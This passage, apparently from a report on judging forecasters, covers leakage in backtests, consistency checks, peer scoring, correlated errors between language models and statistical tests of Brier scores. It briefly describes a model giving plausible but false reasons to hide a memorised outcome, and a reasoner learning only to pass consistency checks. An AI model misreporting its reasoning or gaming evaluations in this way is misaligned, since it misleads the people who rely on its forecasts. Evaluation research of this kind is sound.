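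They then had a model forecast 93 questions from 2025, which it could not have learned about in training. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always answering 50%. With pages containing strong or direct evidence of the outcome, the score was 0.108. All 93 questions had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the effect on a whole backtest would probably be smaller.

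Even a search that returned only old pages could leak information about later events through the order of its results. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018 and got prominent results about the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the pandemic. El Lahib and colleagues recommend frozen copies of the web, which exclude later edits. But if a present-day search engine ranks the frozen pages, their order may still reflect what has happened since.

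### Facts learned in training

A language model may also have learned the outcome itself. Developers usually publish a training cutoff, the date when the model's training data is supposed to end, but they mean it as a guide for users. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly dated the meeting to 15 November. It might have guessed, since newspapers were already discussing a visit in October. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody has since added facts to its standing instructions. But using only events after the release leaves a judge with few to choose from, all of them recent.

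*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) reports that telling a modern model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only indirectly relevant to the question.

### Models that know nothing after a chosen year

The thorough solution is to train a model only on old text. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built the smaller TypewriterLM from text up to 1913. Finance researchers have trained series of models with yearly cutoffs to test trading forecasts without hindsight. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) applies the idea to classical Chinese and tests its model on annals that scholars compiled after the cutoff.

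Researchers can use these models to measure how surprising later events are, given the training text. Levine and colleagues calculated how improbable nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were according to talkie. The improbability rose after 1930, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. They also tested whether talkie could learn to program from examples, although its training text predates digital computers. It solved some problems, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, given a function that encoded a message by shifting letters forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

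Levine and colleagues hope eventually to test whether a model can make scientific discoveries. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A single textbook from 1920 in the training data could ruin that test, and later text is hard to keep out. An earlier version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one has learned about the division of Germany after the Second World War. Luo and colleagues found that their model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 from a journal that the library had catalogued under the year of its first issue. Modern transcription software can also insert present-day facts that are not in the old pages it transcribes.

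These models are also much less capable than modern ones. On easy school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model little more than half its size, scored 77%. On a test of choosing the most sensible way to continue a text, they scored 36% and 66%. Unfamiliar modern English accounts for part of this gap. When Luo and colleagues selected questions on timeless subjects and rewrote them in nineteenth-century prose, the scores were 40% and 54%.

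Leakage is harder to detect in a weak model. After training to follow instructions, TypewriterLM gave the correct year and some correct detail for only 6.2% of the events before its cutoff that Luo and colleagues asked about, so its score of 0.1% on later events is weak evidence that its training data contained no later information. A judge assessing a leading AI system cannot test a weak model in its place, and retraining the leading system for every test date would be far too expensive. The judge usually has to accept that some leakage is possible and estimate its effect.

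### Estimating leakage from the stated reasons

Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, split the reasons a model gives for its forecast into single claims and search for the earliest date each could have been public knowledge. They then weight each claim by the average difference it makes to the forecast when added to various combinations of the others. The leakage rate is the share of this weight that falls on claims nobody could have known at the time.

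They tested three models on 1,942 questions settled before the models' cutoffs and 827 settled afterwards. When they only instructed the models to respect the date, leakage was between 1.0% and 5.2% on the earlier questions and at most 0.6% on the later ones, whose outcomes the models could not have memorized. When they added a date-limited web search, leakage rose to between 4.7% and 13.1% on the earlier questions and between 16.7% and 18.5% on the later ones. All the leakage on the later questions in that test came from the search results.

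To reduce leakage, Zhang and colleagues built a filter that checks the date of each claim, searches again if some are too recent, and bases the final forecast only on claims that pass. On the earlier questions, the filter cut leakage to between 0.8% and 1.8% and worsened the Brier score by at most 0.015 compared with unfiltered search.

The effect varied with the subject. One task was to rank five shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, just before the pandemic. On a scale where random ordering averages 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1, one model scored 0.70 with only the date instruction and 0.61 with the filter. High scores on events no one could have foreseen strongly suggest a spoiled backtest. On Supreme Court cases, where most of the relevant evidence is available before the decision, the filter made almost no difference.

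The method depends on the model giving its real reasons, because a model that remembered an outcome could build a plausible argument from older facts and pass the filter.

### Estimating leakage from the scores

The usual check for leakage compares accuracy before and after the training cutoff and treats a drop as a sign that the model had already seen the earlier answers. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check is unreliable. They tested five leading models only on questions settled at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so none could have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. Accuracy fades without leakage because a model's training data is more informative about the weeks just after the cutoff than about the following year. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores alone cannot separate this fading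 from leakage, however many questions the judge adds, and a record with no drop could still contain leakage.

The judge therefore needs something to compare the scores with. The judge can look for a sudden fall in accuracy at the cutoff, because accuracy should fade gradually if the model hasn't memorised outcomes. The judge can also find a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes and whose accuracy fades at a similar rate. If the first model's score worsens by more than the second's, the difference between the two changes is an estimate of the leakage. The judge can add this to the first model's Brier score on the earlier questions, so a score of 0.15 with an estimated leakage of 0.03 becomes 0.18. A sudden fall measures leakage only near the cutoff, so it doesn't by itself justify correcting the whole record.

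To test these methods on a known case, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. The first copy's documents stated the outcomes and the second's did not, but the training material was otherwise the same. One document per question improved the first copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. At the cutoff, performance fell by 0.052 in the first copy and 0.012 in the second. The first copy's fall was a correct sign of leakage but was larger than the actual leakage, which averaged 0.024 per question. Most of the outcomes were "no", and training on them had also made the first copy too likely to predict "no" on later questions.

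Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of leakage among commercial models. GPT-5.5's advantage over live forecasts made earlier by two related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. Against models from other companies, the fall was only 0.034, which could have been chance. Five other models seemed to show leakage on the usual check, but did not when compared with a suitable second model. Those comparisons could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 to 0.10 or more, so they may have missed smaller leaks.

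Even a partial memory of the outcome can distort a score. Suppose a reasoner without that memory would give 40% to an event that then happens, for a Brier score of 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, the score improves to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would bring. The gain is largest where the forecast made without memory would have been furthest from the truth. In the experiment with two copies, the heaviest exposure improved the score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest. A judge checking a backtest for leakage should therefore start with the most surprising successes.

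## Gather evidence while outcomes are pending

Before the outcome of a forecast is known, a judge can check whether the reasoner's forecasts are consistent with one another, compare them with those of other forecasters, and score its forecasts of events that happen sooner and bear on the final outcome.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%. Suppose a reasoner gives a 7% chance that colds halve by 2040 and, when asked separately, an 88% chance that they don't. A judge who knows nothing about colds can tell that at least one of these numbers is wrong. If the reasoner were willing to bet at its own odds, someone could buy a ticket that pays $100 if colds halve for $7 and one that pays $100 if they don't for $88, and make $5 either way.

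Other contradictions are harder to see. A reasoner might give a party a 50% chance of winning an election, a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, and a 30% chance of both winning and cutting taxes. The first two figures imply 20% for the third, since 50% × 40% = 20%. A bettor can exploit the difference with three bets at the reasoner's own odds:

1. Sell the reasoner a ticket for $30 that pays $100 if the party wins and cuts taxes.
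2. Buy a ticket for $40 that pays $100 if the party cuts taxes, with a full refund if it loses the election.
3. Buy a ticket for $20 that pays $40 if the party wins.

| Bettor's gain | Wins, cuts taxes | Wins, doesn't cut taxes | Loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$70 | +$30 | +$30 |
| Bet 2 | +$60 | −$40 | $0 |
| Bet 3 | +$20 | +$20 | −$20 |
| Total | +$10 | +$10 | +$10 |

The reasoner loses $10 whatever happens. It could prevent this by changing any of the three figures to fit the other two, but the contradiction alone doesn't show which one is wrong.

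Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied this kind of test to chess engines, which play far better than the people judging them. Nobody can say whether an engine has evaluated a difficult position correctly. But anyone who knows the rules can see that rotating the board doesn't change who should win if there are no pawns and neither side can castle. Leela Chess Zero rates positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In 0.6% of 200,000 random positions of this type, rotating or mirroring the board changed its rating by more than 0.25. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, but after Black played the move Leela recommended, the estimate fell to zero.

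More computing time reduced failures only gradually. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before answering, failures fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Looking deliberately for bad cases found up to nine times as many serious failures as random sampling did. A judge who samples a strong reasoner's answers at random may therefore miss rare but gross errors.

Fluri and colleagues also tested two language models that are now obsolete. GPT-3.5-turbo's probabilities for an event and its negation added up to more than 120% or less than 80% in 52.6% of cases, and GPT-4's did so in 10.9%. GPT-4 showed much less improvement on Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A. It failed in 58.8% of cases, compared with 68.6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The Bayes failure rates are not directly comparable with the negation ones, because the Bayes measure took the square root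 of the gap and so counted any gap above 4 percentage points as a failure.

### Which checks track accuracy

A contradiction proves that something is wrong, but a judge also wants to know whether reasoners with fewer contradictions make better forecasts. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested this with ten checks on forecasters built from eight language models. They measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market that started from the forecaster's probabilities. If a forecaster gives 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation, the bettor can guarantee about one cent for each dollar put up to run the market. If it gives 89% and 1%, the bettor can guarantee nearly six cents. Both pairs add up to ten points away from 100%, but the same error yields more profit when a probability is close to 0% or 100%.

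They then compared the violations with Brier scores on two sets of questions that had since been resolved, one from forecasting sites and one that a language model wrote from news articles. In the table, P, Q and R are claims, and a correlation near 1 means less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
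| Negation | P and "not P" add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than P or Q alone, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either alone, and no likelier than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
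| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | P times "Q if P" times "R if P and Q" equals all three together | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by the chances of Q and "not Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks did best, and the election example above violates the first of them. Several others were barely related to accuracy. Part of the correlation arises because better models tend to be more consistent and more accurate. Error rates on a general knowledge exam also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 and 0.38. With few forecasters and ten checks to choose from, the best result probably somewhat overstates how well that check predicts accuracy. The conditional check did well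 on both sets of questions, which makes luck a less likely explanation, but the forecasters were the same in both.

At the time, even a model built for reasoning often contradicted itself. OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check on 58% of the questions from forecasting sites. An answer failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening.

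Paleka and colleagues also wrote 900 questions that settle by the end of 2028 and turned them into 3,000 consistency checks. A judge can run these checks on a new forecaster today. Once the questions settle, the judge can use them to test whether consistency also correlates with accuracy on forecasts made several years ahead. The 2024 results couldn't test this because they used questions that settled within months.

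### Consistent and wrong

Passing every check in the table doesn't show that any of a reasoner's forecasts are good. A reasoner could take all its probabilities from one detailed but mistaken simulation of the world and still pass, because probabilities counted from a single set of simulated futures always fit together.

Repairing a contradiction doesn't help much either. Suppose a reasoner gives 60% to a claim and 50% to its negation, and the judge lowers each by five points so that they add up to 100%. The two Brier scores then add up to 0.405 instead of 0.41 if the claim proves true, and 0.605 instead of 0.61 if it proves false. The repair improves the total by 0.005 in either case, but the total differs by 0.2, forty times as much, depending on whether the claim is true.

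Paleka and colleagues tried such repairs on the small model GPT-4o-mini. A program asked it related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the guaranteed profit. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the repair, but not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Fluri and colleagues had found something similar when they told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Its failure rate fell from 10.9% to 2.9% on negation but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% on paraphrased questions.

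A judge who rewards consistency may get a reasoner that has only learned to pass the checks. One that answers 50% to everything passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks without knowing anything. It fails the conditional check, because it gives 50% for two events both happening when its other answers imply 25%. A varied set of checks is therefore harder to satisfy by accident. Training for accuracy looks more promising than training for consistency. When researchers later trained an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions with known answers, its long-range forecasts also became more consistent.

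### Scoring against other forecasters

A judge can also score forecasts against those of other people before anyone knows the outcome. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, split forecasters with strong records into two separate groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median forecast. If you expect the other group to work hard and judge well, your best guess at their median is your own best estimate of the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people converge on without communicating because each expects the others to choose it.

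People rewarded for agreeing with each other can settle on an inaccurate answer. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Someone who makes no effort says zero, a quick search gives 100 million and serious modelling gives 500 million. If all three say zero, none of them gains by being the only one to change their answer, and the same is true if all three say 100 million. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same figure, their only sensible choice is to do it too.

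Karger and colleagues tested the method by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives on questions whose answers would later be known. The group using reciprocal scoring was as accurate as a group scored on the outcomes, and both were more accurate than a group with no incentive for accuracy. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to estimate how 13 American government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19. No outcome could settle these causal estimates. The first study is good evidence that the incentive makes people try harder. It is weaker evidence about how the method performs on questions where trying harder leads everyone to the same mistake.

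If the other group is too optimistic about pandemics, a forecaster who knows this will score better by matching its optimism than by correcting for it. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records are usually well calibrated, so there is little reason to expect a bias. But those records come from questions that have been resolved, and the forecasters may share a bias on other subjects that no outcome has yet revealed.

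Private knowledge causes a similar problem. A forecaster who has read an obscure article in a foreign language has no reason to use it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. The person who finds it must still persuade enough teammates to shift the median. A reasoner that understood a subject far better than its peers would have this problem on every question, and would lose points for giving correct answers that its peers had missed.

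### Markets that settle themselves

Peer prediction is the general name for paying people according to how their answers relate to other people's. The simplest version pays for agreement, which encourages people to report what everyone already knows. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market to avoid this. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market closes with some fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and the others receive a payment that depends on the final forecast:

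payment = r ln(q/p) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Here p is the previous forecast, q is the new one and r is the final one. Someone who raises the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 units if the final forecast is 70% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. Repeating the same number, the lazy answer that could win Anna's game, earns nothing here because q equals p.

The final forecast stands in for the outcome because the last forecaster has seen what everyone else said. A forecaster might still cheat by exaggerating, because someone who believes the exaggeration will give a more extreme forecast, and confident agreement is rewarded more than hesitant agreement. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if enough forecasters with information of their own follow. Suppose each has a separate clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By their formula, a false report can move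 the expected final forecast away from the cheating forecaster's real belief by at most 20 percentage points when ten more clues follow, and by at most 0.6 points when fifty follow.

The proof assumes that the forecasters start from the same beliefs and that their clues are independent once the outcome is fixed. If they have all read the same faulty report, the later forecasts repeat its mistake instead of reducing its effect, and the market rewards whoever moved the forecast towards the mistake first. Even when the assumptions hold, a forecaster is sure to do best by being honest only if they expect the others to be honest.

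There is little evidence on how such markets work in practice. Srinivasan and colleagues describe earlier tests of peer prediction as limited, with mixed results. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and calls a self-resolving market "a bubble without a fundamental value". It discusses a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which predicted 75% of the results correctly. The replications took so long that the organisers paid traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected payment based on the replications, so their accuracy is not evidence of how well a market would predict if traders knew from the start that only prices would determine their payment.

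### Finding good forecasters sooner

Peer scores can also help identify skilled forecasters. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that an organiser with enough money start with thousands of people, ask at least 100 questions that settle within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock argue in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025) that better scoring can shorten this search.

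The search takes so long partly because luck affects every outcome, as *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* points out. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening. The 30% of the time it doesn't happen, a forecaster who said 70% gets a worse Brier score than one who said 50%. If a good crowd's combined forecast is 68%, comparing both forecasters with the crowd gives the right ranking immediately. If the crowd's forecast is 45%, the comparison favours the worse forecaster, and will do so on every question where the crowd makes that mistake.

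Experiments suggest that crowds are often good enough for this purpose. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* used data from a large geopolitical tournament and found that scores against a stand-in for the outcome were competitive with ordinary scores when there were few questions. In *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, all the forecasters predicted the same events at the same times, and similarity to their peers helped identify the talented ones before any outcome was known. Both results concern human forecasters. A judge could use the same method to screen out bad AI forecasters, but it would be poor at finding one much better than the crowd.

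### What agreement between AI systems is worth

The agreement between FutureSearch and Preseen on the colds question should reassure a judge less if such systems often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models do this on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For another 349 models, on questions that mostly had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

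Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. These models are no longer current, but the trend gives little reason to expect today's more accurate models to be more independent.

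Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, both are right on 64% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 1.3%, so when they agree, they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose they tend to find the same questions difficult, so that both are wrong on 12% of the questions instead of 4%, and they choose the same wrong option in 60% of those cases. Both are then right on 72% of the questions and agree on a wrong answer on 7.2%, so when they agree, they are right 91% of the time. The second model's agreement is still useful, but the chance that the shared answer is wrong is about 9%, more than four times what a judge who assumed independence would expect.

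Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants fitted vacancies and compared the ratings with their own. The errors of models from different companies typically had a correlation of about 0.65. If n forecasts have equally large errors with correlation ρ, their average is as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasts. With a correlation of 0.65, the average of 20 models is as reliable as that of about 1.5 independent ones, and adding more models can't raise that number above 1.54. The true correlation may be lower, since the human ratings were subjective and any mistake in them would look like an error shared by all the models.

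Shared errors also affect AI systems that judge other AI systems. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong. Reciprocal scoring would likewise underrate an exceptionally good reasoner.

Disagreement between systems is informative even if they aren't independent. If one system gives 7% and another 40% on the same evidence, they can't both be well informed, and the judge can ask what each believes that the other doesn't.

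### Early outcomes that stand in for late ones

A judge can sometimes score a step on the way to the final outcome. The earlier invented claim about a nasal spray gave a 15% chance that the FDA would approve one by the end of 2032. Suppose the reasoner also says that colds have a 30% chance of halving by 2040 if the FDA approves the spray and a 3% chance if it doesn't. The expected-evidence check shows how these figures fit together:

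0.15 × 30% + 0.85 × 3% = 7.05%

In early 2033 the judge can score the 15% forecast, and the forecast for 2040 should change to 30% or 3%, depending on the FDA's decision. That decision doesn't test the last two numbers, which describe how approval affects the number of colds. A reasoner could predict FDA decisions well without knowing how many people would use the spray.

An early outcome misleads when its link to the later one is weaker than people think. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, but when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, more than twice as many patients died on the drugs, and the organisers stopped that part of the trial early. A reasoner who recommended the drugs would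 have scored very well if judged only on heart rhythms. Suitable early outcomes are hard to find for distant catastrophes, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) describes proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive". The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers some evidence on a further question, whether accuracy on near events carries over to distant ones.

Claims that settle early can distort a live record just as they distort a backtest. Suppose a perfectly calibrated reasoner gives each of 100 events a 20% chance of happening by 2040. By 2032 perhaps ten have happened, and none of the claims can have proved false yet. If the judge scores only the settled claims, all ten are true, and the reasoner looks far too cautious. The judge can avoid this by waiting until the deadline to score any of the claims, including those that come true early.

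### How much waiting can guarantee

It seems natural that a judge who waits long enough will find out which forecaster is best. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show that this can fail if the delays keep growing. They were studying how to predict computations too large to run by learning from smaller ones, and they illustrate the problem with coins. Forecasters predict the first coin once before seeing it, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on. The coins are fair, so the best forecast is always 50%. A gambler instead always predicts heads with certainty. Here are their total penalties, scored like Brier scores, if the first three coins land tails and the fourth lands heads:

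| Coin | Predictions | Result | Penalty for saying 50% | Gambler's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | tails | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | tails | 2.5 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | tails | 25 | 100 |
| 4 | 1,000 | heads | 250 | 0 |
| Total | 1,111 | | 277.75 | 111 |

The gambler was wrong about three of the four coins but has a much better total. If the fifth coin lands tails, the gambler falls far behind again, and the lead keeps changing forever. A forecaster's regret is its total penalty minus that of the best rival in hindsight. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the rivals include a gambler who always says heads and another who always says tails, no forecaster's average regret is guaranteed to shrink to zero.

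Their solution is to compare two forecasters only on a series of predictions, each made after the previous one has settled. In the example, this leaves at most one prediction per coin, so the gambler gets no extra credit for repeating a lucky guess a thousand times. They prove that a judge can use this rule to choose among forecasters and eventually predict as well as the best possible forecaster. The proof requires that one of the available forecasters already makes the best possible predictions given the evidence, at least on some class of questions, and that the answers to those questions all arrive eventually. It doesn't cover cases where the best available forecaster is good but not optimal.

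It also sets no useful limit on how long the judge might have to wait. With the coins, the judge gets a fourth independent result after 1,111 predictions and a twentieth after about 10¹⁹. Garrabrant and colleagues do calculate general bounds on the wait, but they add that calling these bounds weak "is an understatement".

The delay for the colds question is long but doesn't grow. A reasoner could make thousands of forecasts about infectious disease between now and 2040, and one unexpected discovery could make most of them right or wrong together. A judge who followed the rule strictly would score one forecast from each of 2026, 2040 and 2054, and would have three results by 2068. Forecasts on unrelated subjects can supply evidence faster, if the judge has good reason to think they don't all share the same mistake.

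## Score the conclusions that have been settled

Once outcomes are known, a judge can work out how good a reasoner's probabilities were and how much of its score could be luck. Suppose 100 claims have been settled, 30 of them true, and four reasoners gave a probability for each. Reasoner A said 30% every time. Reasoners B, C and D sorted the claims into the same three groups but gave those groups different probabilities.

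| Reasoner | 40 claims, 2 true | 40 claims, 10 true | 20 claims, 18 true | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |
| B | 5% | 25% | 90% | 0 | 0.098 | 0.112 |
| C | 45% | 50% | 55% | 0.114 | 0.098 | 0.226 |
| D | 15% | 35% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.098 | 0.122 |

### Splitting the score into its parts

When a reasoner uses only a few different probabilities, the judge can work out the three parts of the Brier score (miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty) by hand. Uncertainty is the share of all claims that proved true times the share that proved false, here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The judge then groups claims given the same probability and finds the share of each group that proved true. Miscalibration is the squared gap between the stated probability and the group's share, averaged over all the claims. Discrimination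 is the squared gap between the group's share and the overall 30%, averaged in the same way.

B's miscalibration is zero, because 5%, 25% and 90% of the claims in its three groups proved true. Its discrimination is:

0.4 × (0.05 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.25 − 0.3)² + 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.3)² = 0.025 + 0.001 + 0.072 = 0.098

B's Brier score is therefore 0 − 0.098 + 0.21 = 0.112. Almost three-quarters of the discrimination comes from the 20 claims that B rated at 90%. The 40 claims it rated at 25% contribute almost nothing, because 25% is close to the base rate. A has only one group, with no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score equals the uncertainty, 0.21.

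C has a worse Brier score than A, although it separates the claims exactly as well as B does. If the judge relabels C's 45% as 5%, its 50% as 25% and its 55% as 90%, C's forecasts become identical to B's. The judge should then test the new labels on fresh claims, because labels fitted to old outcomes always look good on those outcomes.

With only 100 claims, B's perfect calibration is also less impressive than it looks. If claims that B rates at 90% proved true only 75% of the time, at least 18 out of 20 would come out true in about 9% of samples. For 18 true claims out of 20, the usual 95% interval for the true rate runs from 68% to 99%. Using more labels makes this uncertainty worse. If B had given 100 slightly different probabilities, each group would contain one claim, the share of true claims in it would be 0 or 100%, and any reasoner would seem to discriminate perfectly. Judges often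 merge nearby probabilities into bands to avoid this, but the result can then depend on where the bands begin and end. The correction that Dimitriadis and colleagues use, described earlier, doesn't require judges to choose the bands.

### What an unbroken record allows

Some reasoners simply assert things. If such a reasoner has made 100 independent claims and all of them proved true, its error rate may still be well above zero. A reasoner that errs at a rate e gets n claims right in a row with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of 3%, it would get 100 in a row right nearly 5% of the time. The highest rate that a judge can't rule out at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability exactly 5%:

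highest error rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Claims without an error | Highest error rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error raises the bound. With one error in 100 claims, the judge can't rule out an error rate of 4.7%, and getting the bound down to 1% takes 473 claims instead of about 300. Even 1% may be too high for some purposes, since a reasoner with that error rate would get about 100 of 10,000 questions wrong.

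The bound depends on how many of the claims are independent. Suppose the 100 claims consist of 20 sets of five, and the claims in each set are either all right or all wrong because they depend on the same election or drug trial. The judge then has only 20 independent results, which give a bound of 13.9%. In practice, claims usually overlap in part, so the judge has to estimate where the bound lies between 13.9% and the figure for 100 independent claims.

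### Telling two good reasoners apart

B and D are harder to separate than B and A. D's probabilities are ten points off in every group, but this worsens its Brier score by only 0.01. Luck affects the score on any one claim much more. In the third group, B scores 0.03 better than D on a claim that proves true and 0.17 worse on one that proves false.

The number of claims needed depends on the average gap d between the two scores and on the standard deviation s of the gap from claim to claim:

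n ≈ 7.85 × s² ÷ d²

With this many claims, a test with a 5% false alarm rate has an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size d. For B and D, s is about 0.067 and d is 0.01, so the judge needs about 350 claims. If the gap were half as large and s were the same, the judge would need four times as many.

The calculation assumes that B and D answer the same claims, so a surprising outcome worsens both scores and much of the luck cancels out. If they answered different claims of similar difficulty, the judge would need about 6,000 claims from each.

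Published comparisons often rest on far fewer. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, compared their forecasts with betting prices on the day before the American elections of November 2026. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives them an average Brier score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for Polymarket. (These figures assume a Democratic win in Alaska, where the count was unfinished. A Republican win would make them 0.108 and 0.130.)

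In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a 52% chance of winning, Polymarket gave him 43%, and he won. If he had lost, the superforecasters' lead over Polymarket would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. They also gave the Democrats a higher chance than Polymarket did in Ohio and Michigan, and the Democrats won both. A national swing towards the Democrats could have produced all three wins, so the 16 races count as fewer than 16 independent tests.

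### Checking the score as outcomes arrive

These sample sizes apply only if the judge fixes the number of claims in advance and checks the result once. But forecasts settle one by one, and the judge may be tempted to stop as soon as the gap looks convincing. An ordinary test with a 5% risk of false alarm has a risk of about 14% if the judge applies it after each of five equal batches and stops at the first positive result. The risk approaches 100% if the judge keeps adding batches and checking indefinitely.

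A judge can use imaginary bets to test whether a reasoner beats a baseline, and can check the result as often as they like without making the test invalid. The judge starts with a stake of 1. After each outcome, they multiply the stake by the probability the reasoner gave to what happened and divide it by the probability the baseline gave. If the reasoner gave a claim 60% and the baseline gave it 40%, the stake grows by half if the claim proves true and shrinks by a third if it proves false. If the baseline is right, the gains and losses balance on average, and a theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939 implies that the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The judge can therefore reject the baseline as soon as the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of error.

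With A's constant 30% as the baseline, B's stake typically reaches 20 after about a dozen claims, so a large difference in skill shows up quickly.

Rejecting the baseline's probabilities is easier than showing that one of two imperfect reasoners is more accurate. For B and D, the judge can use a different bet. After each claim, the judge multiplies the stake by:

1 + 0.9 × (D's Brier score − B's Brier score)

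If B is no more accurate than D, this stake doesn't grow on average, so Ville's theorem applies again. (The 0.9 could be any number between 0 and 1, as long as the judge chooses it beforehand.) Since D might be more accurate, the judge keeps a second stake that backs D, and waits for either stake to reach 40 instead of 20 so that the total risk stays at 5%. B's stake would take about 525 claims on average to reach 40, compared with the 350 for a single look. But the judge can stop early if the gap is larger than expected, or continue if it is smaller, without invalidating the test.

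### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

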